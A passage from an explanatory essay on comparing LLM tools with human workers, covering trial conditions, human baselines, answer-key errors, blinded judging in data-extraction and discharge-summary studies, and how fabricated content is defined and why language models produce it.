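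Trials also add obstacles of their own. A reasonable rule is to keep the limits that the job will impose on each side and remove those that exist only in the trial. Under this rule, a trial would keep tiredness at the end of a shift but remove confusion about an unfamiliar test website, along with any word limit that truncates the tool's answers in the trial but will not apply in use.

### Tools, time, instructions, incentives and attempts

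Applied to the usual conditions of a test, this rule gives roughly the following.

| Condition | People | LLM tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | The databases, templates and colleagues they have at work | The search, files and software the product will have |
| Time | Their normal deadline and workload | The running time and budget it will have |
| Instructions | The brief, plus practice with any unfamiliar format | The brief, plus house rules that staff know without being told |
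| Incentives | Stakes close to those of the job | Not applicable |
| Attempts | One finished piece, including their usual rereading | As many as the product makes before it delivers an answer |

Equal conditions are not always fair. Giving both sides ten minutes makes little sense if the model needs one minute and the person normally takes an hour. A comparison at equal cost is usually closer to the actual decision. Banning reference books deprives people of something they rely on at work, while the model keeps whatever its parameters retain of the books in its training data.

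Developers often refine a tool's instructions over hundreds of trial items, while the human participants first see the format on the day of the test. Both sides should have some practice, and the final items should be new to both. Incentives affect only the human participants, but the effect can be large. Volunteers with nothing at stake may hurry, so Cowley and colleagues recommend including some easy items to detect participants who aren't paying attention.

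When a tool generates five answers and chooses one itself, it is fair to score the one it chose, because that is the answer the user will get. If the researchers instead use the answer key to choose the best of the five, the score describes a product that nobody can use, because there is no answer key at work.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out what an evaluation should disclose about its human baseline. They wrote the standard for AI developers who test whether their models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, but its questions would suit an office trial just as well. At a minimum, a report should give:

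- the number of participants and their qualifications, including the field and experience of anyone it calls an expert
- summary statistics for their performance
- how much time they had and what resources they could use

For full marks, a report with a human baseline should also explain how the researchers recruited and motivated the participants, how long a typical question took, how uncertain the results are, and how the human test differed from the model's. A report without a human baseline should explain why and offer another point of comparison. Under the standard, a report should also give the model's exact version, the prompts, the tools and the method of sampling answers.

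Comparing two of the standard's made-up examples shows why these details matter. In one, 15 experts average 62% on a test. In the other, a model averages 47.3% under standard conditions, but 63.7% with extra supporting software, a larger budget and the best of five answers. A reader who saw only "model 64%, experts 62%" would conclude that the model had caught up.

McCaslin and colleagues warn that a poorly motivated or badly equipped human sample sets the baseline too low, which makes a model look more dangerous than it is. In a safety test, that error at least encourages caution, but an employer who makes it may replace people who were doing better than the tool. The standard covers only reporting, so an unsuitable baseline can receive a full score if the report describes it well.

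### Doctors against MAI-DxO

Microsoft has tested its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, against doctors twice, under different conditions. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the first test, which turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step exercises. The doctor or the AI starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests. A second language model, which has the full case file, releases each finding only on request. When the doctor or AI commits to a diagnosis, a third model compares it with the published one. MAI-DxO is software that makes one language model play a panel of five doctors, including one who challenges the leading theory and one who watches the cost.

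On 22 October 2026, the day the study appeared in *Science*, Microsoft announced the second version in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The study added a set of more typical cases, from patients admitted to hospital after an emergency visit. The exact 2026 scores below come from IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*.

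| | 2025, journal cases | 2026, journal cases | 2026, emergency cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases in the set | 304 (doctors saw 56) | 304 | 325 |
| Doctors could consult | nothing | reference materials | reference materials |
| Doctors correct | 19.9% | 36.1% | 46.8% |
| MAI-DxO correct | 85.5% at best | 83.2% | 80.3% |

Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) describes the system as "more than twice as accurate", which fits the journal cases. The ratio is larger for error rates. The doctors were wrong in 64% of those cases and the system in 17%, so the doctors were wrong nearly four times as often. On the emergency cases, the doctors were wrong 2.7 times as often as the system.

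The doctors in 2025 were 21 generalists practising in the US or the UK, with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four in hospitals. They could not use search engines, language models or any other online source, mainly because the cases are published on the internet and a search might have turned up the answer. This meant they worked without resources that doctors use every day. In 2026 the doctors were again generalists working alone, but they had reference materials, and their score on the journal cases was 16 percentage points higher. The materials may explain much of that rise, but we can't attribute all of it to them because the two studies also differed in other ways, including the set of cases the doctors saw.

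Other conditions in the 2025 study also favoured the system. Its designers could refine it on 248 cases, while the doctors never learned whether their diagnoses were right. The researchers set no time limit but asked the doctors to complete as many cases as possible, and the doctors spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each. The system's 85.5% score came from several simulated panels working in parallel and another panel that chose the final answer. This version ordered tests worth $7,184 per case, while the doctors ordered $2,963 worth.

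These advantages do not explain the gap. A cheaper configuration of MAI-DxO spent $2,396 per case, less than the doctors, and got 79.9% right. The AI systems did slightly better on the 56 newest cases, which the designers had kept hidden from themselves, than on the full set. The best of the 21 doctors reached 41%. The lead in 2026 did not depend on elaborate software either. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 78.9% of the journal cases with only a short prompt, according to UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*, which summarises a TechCrunch report. Adding MAI-DxO raised that by about four points and cut the estimated cost of tests by about $3,000 a case, but it brought no significant improvement on the emergency cases.

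The more serious objection is to the choice of people. The journal publishes these cases because they are hard and instructive. A family doctor who saw one would probably refer the patient to a specialist, which would be correct, but the test counted any answer other than the final diagnosis as an error. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that it is unrealistic to expect one doctor to master the full range of cases, and ask whether the right comparison is with an individual or with a hospital's whole team of generalists and specialists. According to UA.News, the 2026 comparison also left out specialists and teams.

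The right baseline depends on who would use the system. In a remote clinic where a generalist has nobody to consult, it is the individual generalist, and the 2026 result is strong evidence that the system would reach more correct diagnoses than the generalist in cases like these. A teaching hospital would need to compare the system with a team, which neither study did. The 2025 data could have given a rough estimate of a team's accuracy. The doctors made 764 diagnoses of 56 cases, or about 14 per case, so one could count how often the most common diagnosis was right. That estimate would still leave out the discussion and specialist knowledge of a real team.

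The emergency cases suit generalists better, and the system still led by 33 points on them. But the patients were not typical of everyone who comes to an emergency department. According to Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis*, the researchers chose patients with an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis, and excluded those who went straight to intensive care. Since every patient in the set was ill enough for a hospital bed, the test provides little evidence of how often the system would find a disease in someone who could safely go home.

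Both studies also reduced the consultation to an exchange of text. This limits people in the way machines are limited, as in Firestone's second guideline, and it suits the question of who reasons better from the same findings. A hospital choosing between a doctor and a tool would want the comparison to include what the doctor learns from seeing and examining the patient. Microsoft plans a study closer to this at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Consenting patients will use the system alongside their normal care, and researchers will compare its recommendations with doctors' decisions.

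### News answers without a human baseline

Some of the most widely quoted error rates for AI have no human baseline. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries had put news questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity and graded about 3,000 answers. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31%, and major accuracy problems in 20%. The answers date from mid-2025, so the figures describe products that their makers have since replaced.

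45% is a lot for anyone who wants to rely on a single answer without checking it. Whether it is worse than what journalists produce is a separate question. Researchers have measured errors in newspapers since the 1930s, usually by sending published stories to the people named in them and asking what the newspaper got wrong. For *Accuracy Matters* (2005), the journalism researcher Scott Maier surveyed 4,800 people named in stories from 14 American newspapers. They found errors in 61% of local news and feature stories.

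Subtracting one figure from the other would make the assistants 16 points better than newspapers. Using only the 20% with major accuracy problems would make them 41 points better. Neither result means anything, because the two studies differ in nearly every respect that matters:

- **What counted as an error.** The broadcasters counted significant problems, including poor sourcing. The newspaper survey also picked up small factual errors, such as a wrong job title.
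- **Who judged.** A person named in a story knows their own age and job better than any journalist, but may also object to fair coverage. The journalists who graded the assistants worked for organisations that compete with them for readers, and they knew they were grading AI.
- **The unit.** Both rates are per text, but a news story and an assistant's answer can contain very different numbers of claims.
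- **The task.** Reporters gather new information from people and events. The assistants mostly summarised what reporters had already published, so they could repeat a newspaper's errors as well as add their own.
- **The stage.** Editors had usually checked the newspaper stories before publication. Nobody had checked the assistants' answers.

Counting small errors raises the newspapers' figure, while editing lowers it. Without knowing the size of each effect, we can't say which side the raw comparison favours.

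Newspapers' published corrections would be an even worse baseline. In a later study of ten newspapers, *Setting the Record Straight* (2007), Maier found that fewer than 2% of the stories in which people had identified factual errors led to a published correction. Using corrections as the human error rate would make journalists look about fifty times more accurate than their sources thought they were.

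A fair baseline would again depend on the decision being made, which here is the reader's. Someone who asks an assistant about the news could otherwise have typed the question into a search engine and read the first article or two. Researchers could give people the same questions, ask them to write short answers from whatever they found in five minutes, and grade those answers and the assistants' by the same rules. For a broadcaster considering publishing AI answers under its own name, the baseline would be its journalists' answers to the same questions after an editor had checked them.

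## Who decides what is correct: answer keys, blinded judges and two tested fields

Even when people and an LLM tool are graded by the same rules, somebody has to decide which answers are right. The reference standard for deciding this can be an answer key, which gives the correct answer to every item, or a panel of judges who read each piece of work and look for errors. People usually set the standard, and they make errors in this as in other work. A study that treats its key as the truth will count the key's errors against the model.

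### When the key is wrong

Suppose the model is wrong at rate e and the key is wrong at rate r. Suppose also that the two sets of errors are independent, and that when both are wrong about an item, they are wrong in different ways. The model and the key then agree only when both are right, which happens at rate (1 − e)(1 − r). They disagree at rate

1 − (1 − e)(1 − r)

With e at 4% and r at 10%, the model appears to err on 13.6% of items, more than three times its true rate. In a set of 1,000 items, the disagreements would break down like this:

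| Outcome | Items out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Model wrong, key right | 36 |
| Model right, key wrong | 96 |
| Both wrong, in different ways | 4 |
| **All disagreements** | **136** |

The model is right in about 70% of its disagreements with the answer key. Even a perfect model would appear to err on 10% of items. Errors in the key also make tools look more alike than they are. A second model with a true error rate of 2% makes half as many errors as the first, but it still disagrees with the key 11.8% of the time, so the improvement looks small.

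If the answer key's error rate is r and the model disagrees with the key at a rate of d, the model's error rate is (d − r) ÷ (1 − r). The result is very sensitive to r, which few studies measure. When d is 13.6%, the model's error rate is 6.1% if r is 8%, but 1.8% if r is 12%.

If the human workers in the comparison also wrote the key, the distortion favours them, because their answers match the key by definition and their measured error rate is zero.

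### Rechecking the disagreements

A better remedy is adjudication. Another person checks the source for every item on which the model and the key differ and decides which answer is correct, preferably without knowing where each answer came from. In the example, this means checking 136 items instead of 1,000, and it brings the model's measured error rate back to 4%.

Vinatier, Freyermuth and colleagues (2026), in *Core open science practices in major medical journals*, used three Llama models from 2024 to find out whether 303 medical articles shared their data, named a reporting guideline and followed other open science practices. Their answer key was better than most, because three master's students had extracted the information in duplicate and an expert had settled their differences. The same expert later rechecked 181 disputed labels and found the key wrong in 41, including 21 of the 66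 on data sharing.

Disputed labels are more likely to be wrong than others, so the error rate of the whole key is lower than 41 out of 181. But for data sharing, the 21 errors found among 303 articles put the rate at 7% or more. Vinatier and colleagues attribute many of these corrections to disagreement about definitions, such as what counts as sharing data, rather than carelessness.

Adjudication can't find errors that the model and the key share, because nobody rechecks an item on which they agree. Suppose the model makes 40 errors in 1,000 items, and in 20 of them a badly laid-out table misled whoever wrote the key in the same way. The adjudicator will see only the other 20 and report an error rate of 2%, half the true one. Rechecking a random sample of the agreements as well would help reveal these shared errors. In this example, a sample of 200 would contain about four, enough to show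 a problem.

### How often people make errors in data extraction

Researchers have closely studied human-made answer keys in systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a question and often combine their results. Reviewers copy details from each study into a table, such as how many patients took part, what treatment they received and how many died. This step, called data extraction, is slow and others can check the answers, so it has become a common test for language models.

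Vinatier and colleagues say that a person extracting data alone typically makes errors at a rate of 15% to over 40%. They cite Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper (2017), in *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality*, who collected six earlier studies. Those studies used several units and several definitions of an error:

| Unit | What counted as an error | Error rate |
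|---|---|---|
| Outcome in a published review | A choice or figure that differed from the researchers' own review | 8% to 42% |
| Item extracted by one person | An inaccuracy or omission, judged against a key from two extractors | 24% to 28% (medians) |
| Whole review | Any data error that a statistician found | 50% |
| Two trials from one combined analysis | At least one result off by more than 0.1 standard deviations | 63% |

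The last two rows are not rates per item and are little help in judging a single extractor. The first row used the researchers' own review as the answer key, so a choice of outcome marked wrong could have been reasonable. The second row is the best guide to ordinary work, with a human error rate of about a quarter. Inaccuracies (12% to 16%) were slightly more common than omissions (10% to 14%). Experienced extractors did no better than beginners.

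An error rate of a quarter is far above the 1% to 5% that Panko gives for simple actions. One reason is that extracting an item such as "deaths at follow-up" takes several steps. The extractor has to find the right table, patient group and date, and sometimes do a calculation. Another reason is strict marking. *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant, a novel software application for data abstraction* cites a similar rate of about 30% from a study that counted any small discrepancy from the key as an error. Many of these errors do little harm. In the study behind the table's first row, the errors changed the combined estimates of relative risk by only 0.01 to 0.05.

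The usual safeguard is double extraction, in which two people work independently and then resolve any disagreements. In one study that Mathes and colleagues describe, having one person extract and a second verify produced about a fifth more errors than double extraction but took 49 minutes less on average. Double extraction still misses some errors, such as the 41 wrong labels in Vinatier's key.

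Agreement between two extractors also gives a rough estimate of how often each is wrong. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (2026) takes its answer key from a review of 536 papers on COVID-19, in which trained reviewers agreed with one another 74% of the time on average. By the formula above, each reviewer was wrong about 14% of the time if both had the same error rate. The true figure would be higher if they often made the same error, and lower if many of their disagreements were about wording.

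### What models get wrong in extraction

In *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction*, Sercombe, Bryant and Wilson (2025) used a customised ChatGPT, which they describe as version 3.5, to extract data from ten studies in each of two health reviews. It agreed with the human extractor on 91% of fields in the first review and 89% in the second. The model was right and the human wrong in 14 fields of the first review (3.25%) and four of the second (1.16%).

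These percentages imply about 37 disagreements in each review. The person was wrong in more than a third of them in the first review but only about a tenth in the second. If the model was wrong in all the others, its error rate was about 5% in the first review and 10% in the second. Crediting the model where the person was wrong improves its score, but the person still made fewer errors.

Human error rates of 1% and 3% are surprisingly low compared with the quarter that earlier studies found. Errors shared by the person and the model would not be counted, but they probably don't explain the gap. If the person had been wrong in a quarter of the fields, the model could have agreed with them on 91% only by making most of the same errors. More likely, Sercombe and colleagues marked more leniently, or their extractor was unusually careful.

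*Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (Cao and colleagues, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion, that its system, otto-SR, extracted data more accurately than a traditional workflow with two people. The University of British Columbia's UBC Wiki lists the scores as 93.1% for the system, which used OpenAI's o3-mini for this step, and 79.7% for the people, so the people were wrong about three times as often. A study that used the human workflow as its answer key could not have found this, because the people would have scored 100%.

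Marking rules can matter as much as the answer key. *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews* (Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on 384 fields from eight studies of knee surgery. It counted partly correct answers, such as an average without its range, separately. According to its table, GPT-5.2 was wrong in 6.5% of fields and partly correct in another 8%, so its error rate is 6.5% or nearly 15%, depending on whether a partly correct answer counts as an error.

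A stricter rule can lower a score much further. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Evidence Synthesis in Neuroimaging AI* (2026) required answers to match the key exactly, and GPT-5.2 scored 46.5%. All four models scored zero on one field, the main performance metric, because they and the key represented the answer differently. A score of zero for every model is a reason to inspect the key. The articles and questions also differed from those on knee surgery, so the stricter rule does not explain the whole gap in scores.

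Another such reason comes from the knee-surgery study, where both models were wrong on the same 15 fields. Independent errors would have coincided on only one or two. The 15 fields may have been hard, or the key may have been wrong in some of them, in which case both models' correct answers would have been counted as errors. The surgical resident who graded the answers had also verified the key and knew that the answers came from models, so a fresh adjudicator would have been useful.

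In most of these studies, the models left information out far more often than they made it up. In Sercombe's study, the most common error was answering "not specified" when the article contained the information. When the model gave wrong information, it had usually taken it from elsewhere in the article, for example by giving the number of patients at the start as the number at follow-up.

Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, found a similar pattern in three models from 2024. They tested ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 36 studies, mostly about sepsis treatment, and corrected the human answer key whenever they found an error in it. Missing or incorrect values made up 91% of the models' errors. Among errors on trial results, missing values alone made up 73% to 93%, depending on the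 model. Fabrications were usually a small share, though they reached 14% of Gemini's errors on background details.

One exception is *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR* (2026), a case study in health economics in which 13% of an AI tool's extractions were incorrect, 8% were missing and 5% were incomplete. Costs had the highest share of incorrect extractions, at about a quarter. Another exception is *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, in which Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues tested ChatGPT and a research tool called Elicit in 2025 and found seven fabrications, or 4% of the data. If a tool gets about nine items in ten right, 4% is a large share of its errors.

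Defining fields more clearly may improve extraction more than using a better model. *EviStreams* (2026) describes a tool in which reviewers specify exactly what each field should contain before extraction begins. In tests on four sets of clinical studies with models from three developers, the specification affected quality far more than the choice of model. This fits Vinatier's experience with human extractors, who disagreed mainly over what a field meant.

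### Hospital summaries judged blind

A discharge summary is a record for the patient's next doctor of why the patient was in hospital, what happened there and what should happen next. Doctors can write a good summary in many ways, so it can't have an answer key as a table of trial results can. Researchers therefore ask clinicians to judge summaries written by doctors and by models without telling them which is which.

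*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (Williams, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most careful of these comparisons. It covered 100 admissions of three to six days at the University of California, San Francisco. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the narrative part of each discharge summary from the patient's notes, and 22 senior physicians compared the results with the physicians' originals. Two hospital physicians checked each pair for errors against the full notes, and an adjudicator merged their lists. They also scored potential harm from 0 to 7, where 1 means mild, passing distress or inconvenience and 4 means possible permanent harm.

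| Measure | GPT-4 Turbo | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions per summary | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| Inaccuracies per summary | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Fabrications per summary | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| **All errors per summary** | **2.91** | **1.82** |
| Harm score per error | 1.35 | 1.34 |
| Harm score per summary | 0.84 | 0.36 |

The model made 60% more errors than the physicians, and omissions accounted for about four-fifths of the difference. The physicians had slightly more fabrications, though that difference was small enough to be due to chance.

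The two harm scores are compatible because they measure different things. Harm per error is an average, so it stays the same if a writer makes more errors of the same kind. But a patient is exposed to all the errors in a summary. The model's errors were no worse individually than the physicians', but there were more of them. If we add up the harm scores of the errors, as in the earlier calculation of expected harm, the total is about 3.9 for each of the model's summaries and 2.4 for each of the physicians'.

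Each summary's harm score was a separate overall judgement rather than a sum of the scores for its errors. The model's average was 2.3 times the physicians', although it made only 1.6 times as many errors. Several omissions in one summary may do more damage together than they would separately, because the reader has less chance of filling the gaps. Both averages were still below 1. The model made six errors with a score of 4 or more and the physicians made five, but a sample of 100 summaries is too small to compare such rare errors.

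Despite the extra errors, the judges rated the model's and the physicians' summaries about equal in overall quality and had no clear preference. They found the model's summaries more concise and coherent but less comprehensive. The comparison somewhat disadvantaged the model, because it compared unedited drafts with summaries that physicians had finished and filed.

Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, repeated the exercise on a larger scale at a Dutch university hospital. In April 2025 they collected 292 pairs of summaries from 16 departments. GPT-4o wrote one summary in each pair inside the hospital's records system, and physicians wrote the other. Two clinicians rated both summaries in each pair from 1 to 5 for completeness, correctness and conciseness. The median total was 14 out of 15 for both the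 model and the physicians.

The total scores were equal, but the model scored lower for completeness and higher for conciseness. Its summaries averaged 124 words, compared with 204 for the physicians'. Adding the two scores lets brevity make up for missing information, which a doctor taking over the patient may not accept. Both clinicians said they would trust the physician's summary in 95.5% of cases, but the model's in only 85.3%. They both rejected nine of the model's summaries and none of the physicians'. In the model's 20 least complete summaries, the most common gaps were the course of the illness and the plan for managing it.

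In emergency medicine, the model scored higher than physicians. *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* (Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues, 2026) studied the single sentence with which an emergency physician introduces a patient. For 99 visits, 21 emergency physicians compared the original sentence with one by GPT-4o. On a five-point scale, they rated the model's sentences 4.2 for accuracy and the physicians' 3.4, and they also rated the model's higher for completeness and usefulness. Their overall preferences were less clear, as they prefered the model's sentence for 50 visits and the physician's for 38, with 11 ties.

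The format may be one reason for the better result on completeness, since a physician limited to one sentence, like the model, can't be more complete by writing more. The prompt also included three similar examples by physicians, which reduced errors about when things had happened. The judges' reference standard also gave the model an advantage.

### What the judges could check

The judges in the emergency study checked both sentences against the notes the researchers had given the model, but the physician who wrote the original had also seen and spoken to the patient. If the patient mentioned chest pain that nobody recorded in those notes, a physician's sentence that included it would appear unsupported. Golchini and colleagues excluded 12 visits in which the physician and the model had started from different complaints, but they acknowledge that some bias remains and treat their results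 as an upper bound on the model's advantage.

The same problem may have inflated the count of physicians' fabrications in the San Francisco study. If a physician wrote down something they had learned on the last day but had not put in the notes, they would have appeared to invent it. This is a reason for some caution about the finding that physicians fabricated as often as GPT-4 Turbo.

The Dutch judges had the opposite problem, because they saw only the summaries and not the patients' records. They reported no fabrications, but without the record, a judge can spot a fabrication only if it is implausible or contradicts the other summary. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes an AI summary that called the narrowing of a patient's heart valve "severe" when the record listed it as "moderate", an error that would be easy to miss without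 the record. The Dutch result shows that the summaries read well to other doctors, but it is weak evidence that they were accurate.

Judges who were present can check more. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, studied an AI scribe, a tool that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. In July and August 2024, physicians in California assessed 356 drafts from their own consultations. They found omissions in 18% and fabrications in 11.5%. Nine fabrications and seven omissions could have caused serious harm, so a fabrication was about twice as likely as an omission to be potentially serious.

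Those physicians knew what had been said, but they also knew that a machine had written the draft, and they had no human notes for comparison, so their rates can't show whether the scribe was better or worse than a person. The rates do suggest that the number of fabrications found in a study depends partly on what its judges know, though transcribing a conversation is also a different task from summarising a file.

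Some researchers use a language model as the judge. In *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation*, a model scored summaries of newborns' hospital stays against the full records. Clinicians had written some of the summaries, and another model had written the others. Using a model as the judge is much cheaper than paying physicians to read everything. But if the judge tends to miss the same facts as the model that wrote the summary, those omissions will go uncounted, just as shared errors do with an answer key.

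### What newer models changed

The Dutch and emergency studies appeared in 2026, but GPT-4o dates from May 2024. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested later models on a related document. When a patient with acute poisoning enters a Chinese hospital, a senior physician writes a record of the diagnosis and treatment plan. In November 2025, the researchers had GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 write these records for 256 past patients from the earlier notes. Three senior emergency physicians judged the records without knowing who had written them.

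| Measure | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions per record | 1.45 | 1.62 | 0.68 |
| Inaccuracies per record | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Fabrications per record | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| **All errors per record** | **2.31** | **2.56** | **1.38** |
| Harm score per error | 1.35 | 1.38 | 1.32 |
| Harm score per record | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.45 |

As with GPT-4 Turbo, the newer models omitted about twice as much as the physicians, fabricated about as often and made errors of similar severity. The physicians' fabrications included blood-pressure drugs that the record listed but the patient never received. The newer models compared better with the physicians on quality than GPT-4 Turbo had, but a quality score and an error count can rank the same writers in opposite orders. DeepSeek's records scored 24.1 out of 25, slightly above the physicians' 23.9, despite containing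 nearly twice as many errors. Its lead came from its lists of alternative diagnoses and its assessments of the patient's prospects.

The study deserves less weight than its size suggests because some of its statistics are inconsistent. Zhu and colleagues report no significant difference in harm per record, but with 256 records in each group, the averages and spreads they give imply a clear difference. They also report that each model produced more records with potential for permanent harm or worse (five for GPT-5.1 and eight for DeepSeek) than the physicians did (two).

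The task and the hospital differ from those in San Francisco, so the two tables can't show how much models improved between 2024 and 2025. They do show that a newer model doesn't necessarily omit less than a physician. Williams and colleagues suggest that more detailed instructions might reduce omissions but make the summaries longer. If so, part of the gap comes from how much the model was told to include rather than from what it can find.

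### Can a judge be blind to style?

Removing the author's name does not always hide who wrote a summary. In the Dutch study, the model's summaries ranged from 68 to 176 words and the physicians' from 40 to 966, so any summary longer than 176 words was a physician's. In San Francisco, the physicians used more abbreviations, and their summaries had more gaps where software had removed personal details. Mehri and colleagues mention earlier work by their group in which clinicians correctly identified most of the model's summaries.

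Recognizing AI text can bias a judge's ratings in either direction. A judge who distrusts AI may look harder for errors, while an enthusiast may forgive them. Recognition could explain part of the Dutch gap in trust, since the judges trusted the model's summaries less but rated their correctness about the same. The missing information could also explain the gap. Recognition doesn't always reduce trust, because in the group's earlier work clinicians trusted both kinds of summary about equally even though they could usually tell them apart.

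Researchers can disguise the model's style. Golchini and colleagues gave GPT-4o a guide to medical abbreviations, partly because judges might have recognized its sentences if it had spelled everything out. This makes the comparison fairer, but the results then apply only to a tool given the same instructions. A simpler precaution is to ask the judges to guess who wrote each text. The blinding worked if they are right about half the time, and if they are usually right, the researchers can at least compare the ratings judges gave when they guessed correctly with those they gave when they guessed wrong.

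A judge who does not know who wrote a text may still prefer smooth prose and read it less critically. Data extraction largely avoids this problem, because a number in a table has almost no style. In *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Data Extraction With a Large Language Model*, Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025) compared human extraction with extraction by Claude models followed by human verification. The adjudicators did not know which method had produced which data. They still had to use subjective judgement to classify the errors, but writing style could hardly influence it.

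Researchers can bring summaries closer to that situation by separating the facts from the prose. One person splits each summary into individual claims, and another checks the claims against the record in random order, without seeing the summary itself. This catches inaccuracies and fabrications, but finding omissions still requires a list of required facts.

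## Confident fabrication: what it is, why it happens and how it differs from human invention

The judges in the hospital studies counted fabrications separately from other errors, which requires a definition that all judges will apply in the same way. A fabrication is specific content with no basis in any source, presented as fact. Suppose a company's accounts give revenue of £42 million for 2025 and £38 million for 2024, and someone asks an LLM tool for the 2025 figure.

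| Answer | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| £41 million, from a newspaper that got it wrong | Wrong fact | It has a source, though a bad one |
| £38 million | Misreading | The figure is in the accounts, under another year |
| A summary with no revenue figure | Omission | It leaves something out and adds nothing |
| "Perhaps £45 million, but I haven't seen the accounts" | Marked guess | It doesn't claim to be a fact |
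| £47.3 million, which appears nowhere | Fabrication | It is specific, baseless and stated as fact |

Lying depends on what the writer believes, while "fabrication" describes only the content. A finance director who writes £47.3 million while knowing that the true figure is different has both lied and fabricated a figure. A director who knowingly presents the 2024 figure as the latest has lied, but has not fabricated the number.

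The "no basis in any source" part of the definition is hard to apply because nobody can search every source. Checkers have to infer that a basis is missing from a failed search, and searches can fail for other reasons. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* examined citations that five models gave in answers about orthodontics. Some database requests had failed for technical reasons, and counting those citations as missing would have raised the measured rate from 74.2% to 89.8%.

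### Real cases, true claims and misremembered titles

Suppose a brief cites a real case for a holding that isn't in the opinion. If the writer garbled something in the opinion, such as an argument the court rejected, the error is a misreading. If the opinion doesn't discuss the subject at all, the holding is a fabrication, even though the case is real. A checker often can't tell which happened, so it makes sense to count these errors separately, as misrepresentations. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions by the French lawyer Damien Charlotin, has separate categories for fabricated authorities, false quotations and misrepresented authorities.

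A correct claim with an invented reference is easier to classify, since only the reference is fabricated. This is still an error, because readers can't use the reference to check the claim, but it may do little harm. In AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), Charlotin says that some lawyers with hallucinated citations still win because they are right on the merits. Scientists disagree about how serious the error is. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), two former editors of medical journals want journals to retract any paper that contains an invented reference. David Resnik, who studies research integrity at the US National Institutes of Health, would first ask how much the paper's results depend on that reference.

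A misremembered title is normally just a wrong fact. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*, describe a reference to "Twin-systems for explaining ANNs using CBR". The actual paper has a much longer title, but the authors and conference match, so a reader can find it with some effort. They also found 16 papers that gave the same wrong title for a paper on an image-recognition method called AugMix. That error probably came from the "cite" button on a website that hosts conference papers.

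*Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found a harder case in computing-education research. The reference had a real title and the right conference, but all the listed authors were wrong and no paper began on the page it gave. The study counted the whole reference as hallucinated, although only the authors and page numbers were fabricated. An audit that checks only whether titles exist would not count this reference, so two audits of the same papers can report different hallucination rates.

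### From recognising statements to writing them

Most explanations of fabrication start from the way developers train models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a mathematical version. They define hallucinations broadly as plausible falsehoods, a definition that includes miscounting the letters in a word. In one example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

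The first half of their argument concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. They compare writing valid statements with the easier task of recognising them. The recognition task uses a set of statements, half of them valid ones from the training text and half of them false ones chosen at random. A language model can sort the set because it gives every statement a probability. A statement counts as valid if its probability is above 1 divided by the number of possible false statements, and as false otherwise.

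Each kind of sorting error implies errors in what the model writes:

- Suppose a share f of the false statements lands above the cutoff. Since each of them has a probability higher than the cutoff, together they make up at least a share f of the model's output.
- Suppose a share g of the valid statements lands below the cutoff. If the model's probabilities match the training text overall, about a share g of its own output also comes from below the cutoff. Valid statements can account for very little of this, because there are few of them and each has a tiny probability. Nearly all of it must be false.

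The model's error rate in writing is therefore at least about f + g. Its error rate in sorting is the average of f and g, because the pile is half valid and half false. This gives the main result:

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − (valid answers ÷ false answers) − δ

The last term, δ, measures how badly the model's probabilities match the training text at the cutoff. For a birthday there are 364 false answers and two valid ones (the right date and "I don't know"), so the middle term is about 0.5%. If a model sorts 10% of such statements wrongly and δ is close to zero, at least 19% of its statements about birthdays will be false.

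Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If a model gave too little total probability to the statements above the cutoff, raising all their probabilities would improve its predictions, and training makes such improvements. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would write nothing false, but its δ would be large because it would match the training text very poorly.

### Facts that appear only once

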